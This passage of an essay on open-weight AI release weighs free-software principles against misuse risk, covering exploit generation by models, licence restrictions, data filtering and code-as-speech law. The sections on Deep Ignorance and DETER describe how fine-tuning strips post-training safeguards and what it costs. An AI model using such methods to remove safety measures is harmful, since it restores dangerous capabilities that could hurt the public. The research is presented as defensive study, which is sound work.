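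A later experiment shows more directly what an unskilled attacker might do. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 offline against six recent releases of the Firefox browser. It succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 each, but similar attempts against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers had also spent more than $100,000 on preparation before the Firefox attacks succeeded, so a beginner couldn't have started with $1,000, though a gang could spread the preparation cost over many victims. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

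### Encryption and security-testing tools

Defenders of open release can point out that people have called useful software dangerous before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a program that let people encrypt their email. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Officials feared that criminals and foreign spies would use it to hide their messages. Some did, but encryption now protects nearly every online payment, and far more people would suffer without it than suffer because of it.

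Security-testing tools are a closer comparison. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that looked for known weaknesses in computers on a network. Critics said it would let any amateur break into computers on the internet. The predicted wave of break-ins didn't come, and administrators used the program to check their own machines. Farmer later surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites and found serious weaknesses in well over half, which suggests that their owners had badly needed such a tool. Security professionals now use much more powerful programs of this kind every day.

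Defenders benefit from the same model abilities as attackers, and restricting a model may burden honest people more than criminals, who can get it elsewhere. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company couldn't use leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A policy that gives the best models only to approved defenders will leave out some people who need them urgently.

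But defenders can also gain without open release. Anthropic says that the organisations to which it gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had several months to work on repairs before GLM-5.3 appeared. SATAN's developers could help thousands of strangers in this way only by publishing the program.

Encryption is also a poor comparison because encrypting an email protects the sender without breaking into anyone else's system. Encryption can help a criminal hide, but it doesn't show him how to commit the crime. The network scanner SATAN is a closer comparison because it could help him choose a target, but it looked only for weaknesses that experts already understood. GLM-5.3 can find unknown weaknesses and write code to exploit them.

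The owner of a computer that SATAN had found to be vulnerable could usually fix it by changing a setting or installing an update, but many organisations are slow to do even that, as some were after Heartbleed. Slow organisations will be in much more danger if models can turn a published fix into an attack within two days. Ament and colleagues advise programmers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them. Capable open models have therefore made it more dangerous for open source projects to follow their ordinary habit of publishing each change as soon as somebody writes it.

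Encryption and SATAN also come to mind as precedents because they turned out well. Smallpox is a precedent for restricting access. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments confined the known samples of the virus to two laboratories, and hardly anyone thinks more scientists should have received one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each release decision on demonstrated safety and the risk in context rather than precedent. That seems right, since the precedents differ mainly in how dangerous the thing was and how well people could defend themselves against it.

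### What probability of harm is too high?

Stallman allows in a footnote that some harmful programs shouldn't be available at all, but he doesn't say how harmful they have to be. For a rough threshold, let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model now rather than later, *H* the harm from a disaster that it might make possible, and *p* the amount by which the release raises the disaster's probability. On average, the release does more harm than good if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *B*/*H*.

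Suppose that *B* is $5 billion. The costs below are invented, though the last one values each death at $10 million, which is close to the figure US government agencies use.

| Disaster | Cost (*H*) | Release does more harm than good if it raises the probability by more than |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks | $50 billion | 10 percentage points |
| A long failure of several countries' power grids | $1 trillion | 0.5 percentage points |
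| A pandemic that kills a million people | $10 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |

When the harm is computer break-ins, a model has to be quite dangerous before its benefits stop justifying its release. Attacks are frequent and most of the damage can be repaired, so people can also learn from experience. It isn't clear from the public evidence that GLM-5.3 is that dangerous. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to allow for safety testing. A longer delay would have given defenders more time to prepare.

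For a pandemic, the permitted increase in risk is too small for any test to measure. Evaluators can test whether a model helps a student with laboratory work, but they can't tell whether it has raised the chance of a pandemic by 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points, and only the smaller increase would be acceptable by this calculation. They also can't wait to see what happens, because even one disaster would be unacceptable.

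Other defences can lower *p*. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter checks on people who order synthetic DNA, which a would-be poisoner needs no matter how good his instructions are. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Ben Brooks also questions the assumption that restricting models is the main protection against the worst risks. If DNA manufacturers checked every order properly, a developer could safely publish a more capable model. But the developer has to judge the defences that exist at release, even if governments should have built better ones. The developer may also be able to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the model.

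Average harm doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians, and most of us accept this partly because nearly everyone benefits from roads and because injured people can claim compensation. But a hospital patient whose operation is cancelled after a break-in may never have used an open model, and she can't sue an anonymous thief. She could reasonably ask for a limit lower than the one in the table, or for a fund to compensate victims.

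The size of the possible harm should also affect who has to produce the evidence. If a company wants to publish a small model that translates medical leaflets, anyone who wants to stop it should have to show that the model is dangerous. If the company wants to publish a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it would expose millions of people to a risk they haven't accepted, so it should have to show that the risk is small enough.

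## Limits on use: licence terms, omitted capabilities and staged access

A developer who fears that people will misuse a model could, without keeping it private, publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the model, or give some people access before others. A licence that forbids certain uses is incompatible with free software, because freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose.

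### Stallman's case against restricting use

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman considers a licence that forbids using a program for torture. He thinks it would fail because only the state can enforce a licence, and a state that tortures people will ignore the condition or find a legal excuse. A condition against fraud would be pointless because fraud is already a crime, and a free licence doesn't protect anyone from prosecution.

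People also disagree about which uses are wrong. The animal rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to vertebrates. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, so he wouldn't want that restriction. He also isn't a pacifist, and has encouraged armies to adopt free software because they can check it for back doors.

An operating system contains hundreds of programs, and each author could add conditions. Stallman imagines one program that may process any vegetable except spinach and another that may process only spinach. Users would have to check many licences before each task, and he expects most would switch to proprietary systems.

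He would object even if restrictions worked perfectly, because he thinks developers shouldn't have this kind of power over users. Nobody would accept a pen that came with conditions about what its owner could write. People will write terrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but pen makers still shouldn't control what their customers write.

### Whom a licence can stop

A licence won't deter a thief who plans to break into a hospital, since he is already risking prison and the developer is less able than the police to find him. Stallman's point about states therefore applies to criminals too, and it is even stronger for models than for programs.

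A software licence works because the author owns the copyright and can withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that developers own a copyright in weights, which courts may regard as purely functional. A developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from a friend may not have. Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had yet tried to enforce its terms, apart from suspending some accounts. For example, the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using it to harass people, but its makers had not sued any of the many people who used it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

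Henderson and Lemley conclude, like Stallman, that statutes rather than private terms should separate good uses from bad ones. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make nonconsensual nude images, and the suit didn't depend on the models' licences.

But punishment works badly when culprits are hard to find. Suppose a break-in earns a thief $1 million and the police catch one thief in a hundred. A fine would have to exceed $100 million to make the crime unprofitable on average, and hardly any thief could pay it. Punishment is even less use against someone who plans to start an epidemic and doesn't expect to survive it. For harm this grave, the law usually intervenes earlier, for example by controlling who may buy explosives as well as punishing people who set off bombs.

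Stallman's advice to rely on the law is compatible with a law against publishing certain models. His argument shows that developers shouldn't make private rules for users, but not that a legislature must wait for somebody to be hurt before it acts.

Licences can better restrain organisations that are easy to find and want to stay within the law. For example, an insurer might use a model to invent excuses for rejecting claims in a country where this is legal. A licence that forbids it might work, because the insurer's lawyers would read it. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should make nerve gas, but the law already forbids that. People are more likely to disagree about uses that are still legal, so licences are most useful where Stallman's worry about disagreement is strongest.

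Models' licences also conflict in the way he feared. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms of five model families. The DeepSeek licence it examines restricts military uses, and Stable Diffusion's restricts some medical and legal ones, so an army doctor who combined the two models might break both licences. Alibaba's Qwen models carry the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, but Qwen also has a usage policy that its model documentation doesn't mention.

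Users don't seem to have switched to proprietary models because of these terms, and many apparently ignore them. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how licences change as developers build applications on models from Hugging Face. When a model had a licence written specially for AI, the application kept that type of licence only 4.2 percent of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence had dropped that type. The study tracked labels, not legal duties, and an application's own code can properly have a different licence from the model it uses. Still, someone who sees only the application's label won't learn that StarCoder's terms forbid certain uses.

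### How a model differs from a pen

A pen supplies only the ink for a letter, so the writer has to know what to say, but a model can also supply the content. If somebody uses a model to get instructions for making a poison, the developer who trained it on chemistry has contributed much more than a pen maker does to a letter.

This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for what they release, but it doesn't follow that they should govern users through licences. If a chemistry teacher worries about poisoners, she can leave poisons out of the course, and it would be odd for her to teach students how to make a poison and then have them promise not to use it.

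The comparison with pens also shows what is wrong with many actual licence terms. Under Llama 4's licence, a user who breaks the usage policy can lose the right to use the model. Meta wrote the policy and would be the first to decide whether someone had broken it. A newspaper using Llama to investigate Meta would have reason to worry about losing that right, even if Meta never threatened it. A developer would have much less power if its licence had a short, fixed list of forbidden uses and a court settled disputes.

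Legislatures can also set licence conditions. A 2024 California law requires developers of large AI systems to include hidden marks in the images and other content their systems generate, and their licences must require other companies to keep this feature. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Stallman's objection to private power has less force here because elected representatives chose the rule, but a developer still can't delete copies of published weights.

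### The Hippocratic License

Some programmers reject freedom 0. Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the first Hippocratic License, named after the oath in which doctors promise to do no harm. In an announcement from the Organization for Ethical Source, which she co-founded, she argues that traditional open source wrongly treats technology as neutral. She says the use of open source by huge companies, governments and armies has shown the limits of this view.

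Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License forbids using software to violate human rights. The Organization for Ethical Source admits the licence doesn't meet the Open Source Definition and says it was never supposed to. The organization asks developers to consider the people whom software affects, as well as the people who run it. This seriously challenges the argument that users should control their software, because that argument gives a hospital's patients no say in the software the hospital runs.

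The organisation addresses the problem of disagreement by basing its standards on international agreements that most countries have accepted, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These are a better basis than one programmer's opinion. But countries that have signed the same agreement still argue about what it means for strikes or blasphemy, and a company would have to guess which interpretation a court would choose. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that a business could break an earlier version of the licence merely because people thought one of its customers was violating privacy rights.

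The licence also lets victims of abuse sue. This partly answers Stallman's point about states, because a villager whose own courts are corrupt might be able to sue a multinational company elsewhere. It also means enforcement doesn't depend on a volunteer programmer who can't afford a lawyer. But the organisation says it can't be certain the licence is enforceable until a court has tested it. According to The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, few projects have adopted such licences.

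### Responsible AI Licenses

Use restrictions have been more popular for models than for software. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people use and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) counts Llama's and Gemma's terms among these licences. It found that, of the roughly 650,000 models on Hugging Face that had a licence, 12.1 percent had one with such restrictions and 61.5 percent had an ordinary open source licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in downloads for the first eight months of 2025, when models with acceptable-use terms received 9.7 percent and models that anyone could use freely received 55.1 percent.

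McDuff and colleagues support these licences and built a website that helps people write them. The site adds ten standard restrictions to every licence and offers fifteen optional ones. People used it to make 308 licences in 14 months. They often chose to forbid disinformation, but less often chose to forbid use in warfare or in activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues think users found it harder to imagine a model that writes text causing such harm. If so, developers are less likely to forbid the uses that could do the most harm.

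Some large developers have given up their restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model under a restrictive licence, then R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bound users to a separate list of prohibited uses, but in April 2026 the company released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), developers could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Stable Diffusion's developers dropped their restrictions but later restored them.

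McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for detecting licence violations are "severely lacking". A program can scan code and detect that it uses a particular model, but it can't easily tell whether someone is using that model to spread lies. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) wondered whether the drafters of one such licence really meant to pursue offenders, and how much of the point was "expressing ethical concern".

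Expressing concern in a licence may do some good. An engineer whose manager asks her to build something cruel can say that the licence forbids it. But this helps only if she knows the licence exists, and the StarCoder figures suggest that many downstream users wouldn't know about it.

### The Free Software Foundation's verdict

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation declared these licences nonfree and unethical. In a summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, the foundation said that any software licence that denies users their freedom is both "by definition". It is right that these licences are nonfree, because a licence that forbids some uses denies freedom 0. But a definition can't show that a licence is unethical, so that claim needs an argument.

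The Foundation's post, which Slashdot quotes at length, raises several objections to the licences. One is that they don't require developers to provide what users need to control a model, such as the training data and source code. This is true, but the MIT licence doesn't require it either, and the Foundation accepts that licence as free. The objection is about what developers leave out of a release, and it would still apply if the licences had no use restrictions.

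Its better argument is that the restrictions stop people from using software for the common good. Suppose a model's licence forbids surveillance, and a human rights group wants to use the model to search hours of video for evidence of police violence. That use might break the licence, and the group is more likely to obey the licence than a secret police force is. A restriction can easily do more harm than good if only honest people follow it.

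Mitchell argues in *This Mess We're In* that the GNU General Public License is itself an ethically motivated licence that discriminates against companies that sell closed software. He is right that it isn't neutral, but it restricts what people may do when they distribute a program, and anyone may run the program privately for any purpose. The Foundation can consistently defend this condition on distribution and reject limits on use, because the condition exists to give other users the same four freedoms.

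The Foundation recommends strong copyleft instead. That may be good advice for the software that trains and runs models, but it is doubtful for the weights. If nobody owns a copyright in weights, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, a copyleft licence is no more enforceable on them than a responsible-use licence. Copyleft also wouldn't stop the thief, and the Foundation doesn't suggest it would.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

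Stallman would let developers influence how people use their programs only by choosing which functions to write. He says they have no duty to add features that mainly help with activities they disapprove of. A programmer who dislikes spam can write an email program that sends one message at a time.

The closest equivalent for a model is to leave dangerous documents out of the training data. A developer could do this and still grant all four freedoms. It could also meet the demand for training data by releasing every document it used, since the dangerous ones would not be among them.

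O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training data makes a model safer after its weights are public. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection. In another version, for the last phase of training, a small model checked the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

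The researchers then asked the models questions about subjects related to biological weapons, choosing ones whose answers were not themselves dangerous. On a version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

The more important test was whether outsiders could teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards only after training, whose safeguards failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles also undid those later safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

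This resistance is useful but limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think collecting the right text would be the greater obstacle, since other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the collection and tests that O'Brien's team used. That expense would stop many amateurs, but not a government or a wealthy terrorist group.

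The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied. When the researchers gave them the relevant scientific abstracts, they answered questions about the abstracts well. An extra safeguard, which scrambled the model's internal activity on these subjects, mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the documents by searching, the model may not be helping him much. It could still help an attacker who can find the documents but can't understand them.

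Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of the same size. A multiple-choice test can't show whether someone could make a weapon. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion weights in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as the models grew. This is encouraging, but those models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

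Filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can leave out most texts about dangerous viruses and still have a good general model. Leaving out whatever helps a model break into computers would be much harder, because finding flaws in programs requires many of the same skills as writing programs.

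### Is omission the same as not writing a feature?

Omitting documents from the training data seems to fit Stallman's permission well. Some developers of biology models already do this. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, leaves out viruses that infect animals and plants. A vaccine researcher may find a filtered model useless for her work, but nobody forbids her to use it, and she is free to train it further on her own papers. Under the argument from social benefit, her loss is a reason not to filter, but it doesn't show that the developer has mistreated her.

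The comparison is weaker in one respect, because users can usually see that a program lacks a feature. If an email program can't send bulk messages, it has no button for doing so. A model that lacks knowledge may give a confident wrong answer, and a doctor may not realise that the developer removed some virology from the training data. A developer could also use the same method to remove information about a massacre that its government would like people to forget. Developers who filter training data should therefore say what they removed and why, in enough detail for users to notice the gaps.

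But full disclosure can defeat the purpose of filtering. If the original collection and the filtered version are both public, anyone can compare them and recover the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, although these were fairly harmless. A developer removing real weapons research would have a strong reason to keep some of the remaining data private too, and users would then lose part of freedom 1.

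Newer methods do more than filter the training text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical articles as one trained with filtering alone.

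This method is more like building a program so that other people will struggle to add a feature than like leaving the feature out. Stallman would probably dislike that, because he thinks users should be able to change their copies. But the method aims to stop only one kind of change, whereas the lock on a television stops every change to its software. If it blocked only knowledge of how to start epidemics, most users would lose almost nothing they had good reason to want. It would be much harder to defend if it also kept a rural clinic from teaching the model medicine.

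### Publishing later or to fewer people

A developer can also change who gets a model and when. In a 2024 report quoted by Henderson and Lemley, the US government's telecommunications agency described a "staged release" in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. The table compares staged release with the other options, on the assumption that the developer supplies the training data and code whenever it supplies weights.

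| Arrangement | Run for any purpose (0) | Study and change (1) | Share copies and changed versions (2 and 3) | What a thief must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for everyone, with forbidden uses | No | Yes | Only on the same terms | Ignore the licence |
| Weights for everyone, with dangerous knowledge left out | Yes | Yes, unless the developer hindered changes | Yes | Supply the missing knowledge |
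| Weights for everyone after a delay | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay | Wait |
| Weights for vetted users who promise secrecy | Depends on the contract | Yes | No | Obtain a copy from one of them |
| Hosted access for vetted users | No | Very little | No | Get past the checks |

Delaying release conflicts least with the four freedoms. While a developer keeps its model private, nobody else has a copy, so Stallman has no objection. When the developer releases it, everyone gets the same freedoms at once. Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, is a precedent. For years its author released each new version under a licence that restricted commercial distribution, then released it under the GNU General Public License about a year later. Users of the newest version lacked some freedoms, but they knew roughly when they would get them.

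A delay is useful only if people use the time, for example to repair the flaws that the model can find, and it also needs an end. A laboratory that says it will publish "when it is safe" has promised very little, because it alone decides when that is. It could instead commit to publishing by a set date unless outside experts find a specific danger.

Vetted access to weights conflicts with freedoms 2 and 3. If a hospital may give copies to anyone, the developer's checks on the hospital achieve little. Most hospitals would be careful, but if 50 organisations had copies and each had an independent 2 percent chance of passing one on in a year, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one did. The developer would therefore ask them all to promise secrecy, as Xerox asked the man at Carnegie Mellon to do.

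The promise that angered Stallman protected only a company's business, whereas a hospital that keeps a dangerous model secret protects other hospitals. Stallman could rightly object that most of the strangers the hospital refuses are harmless, so the developer should restrict as few models as possible, for as short a time as possible.

A provider that hosts its model can make finer distinctions between users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only when its user is trustworthy. The vaccine researcher could then do her work, though she would depend on the provider's permission.

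Vetting gives somebody the power to decide who is trustworthy. A company might favour its customers, and a government might exclude foreigners or its critics. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would make the decisions less arbitrary. Small organisations would probably still wait longest, because they have no compliance department to handle the application.

### Code as speech

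A government that wants to forbid publishing some weights may face the objection that publishing them is speech. In the United States this argument began with encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The State Department told him the program counted as a weapon and he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge agreed that source code is speech.

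In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the result in *Bernstein v. United States*. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. But the panel stressed that it was not saying all software is expressive. *Bernstein* is also a weaker precedent than people often suppose, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

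In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because it thought the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A law against publishing the weights of a model that can break into computers would probably rely on the same distinction.

In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso extends the argument to models, writing that they "encapsulate and communicate ideas", so any law against sharing them must be proportionate to a real danger. The claim is clearly right about some parts of a release. A paper that explains how a developer trained its model is speech, and so is the training code, which other programmers read to learn the method.

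It is harder to say whether weights are expression. The fact that nobody can read them doesn't settle the question, because nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, and a song is certainly expression. But a songwriter chose the words and tune that listeners hear, while no developer chose the individual weights or knows most of what the model will write. Developers do make some expressive choices, such as training a model to discuss politics in a certain way. That may be enough to protect those choices from censorship, but it doesn't make every ability of the model part of the developer's message. If the model can also write code that breaks into a browser, the developer probably didn't mean to express anything by that.

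If courts consider model weights purely functional, developers may find it hard to defend a free speech claim for them, and licences that rely on copyright may also be hard to enforce. But free speech protection doesn't depend on copyright: a newspaper can have a right to print a list of telephone numbers even if nobody holds copyright in the list.

Even if weights are speech, a restriction may be justified. Warso accepts this, but in 2023 she thought the worst dangers were still imaginary. She compared an open model to a book about setting up a biology laboratory, which a few readers might misuse. But a capable model may be able to look at a user's failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a book can't do. The evidence about hacking has also changed since she wrote, because people can now download a model that builds complete attacks. Her demand for proportionality still seems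 right. It would rule out a ban on all open weights, but perhaps not a ban on a model that independent testers had found to give serious help with a biological weapon.

A laboratory's right to publish does not oblige it to do so, and it may still do wrong by publishing, as a newspaper may by printing a private letter.

The panel's complaint about unchecked officials is useful whether or not weights are speech, and it applies to the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. A law on dangerous weights could specify what testers must find before officials may forbid publication, give them a deadline, and let the developer appeal to a judge.
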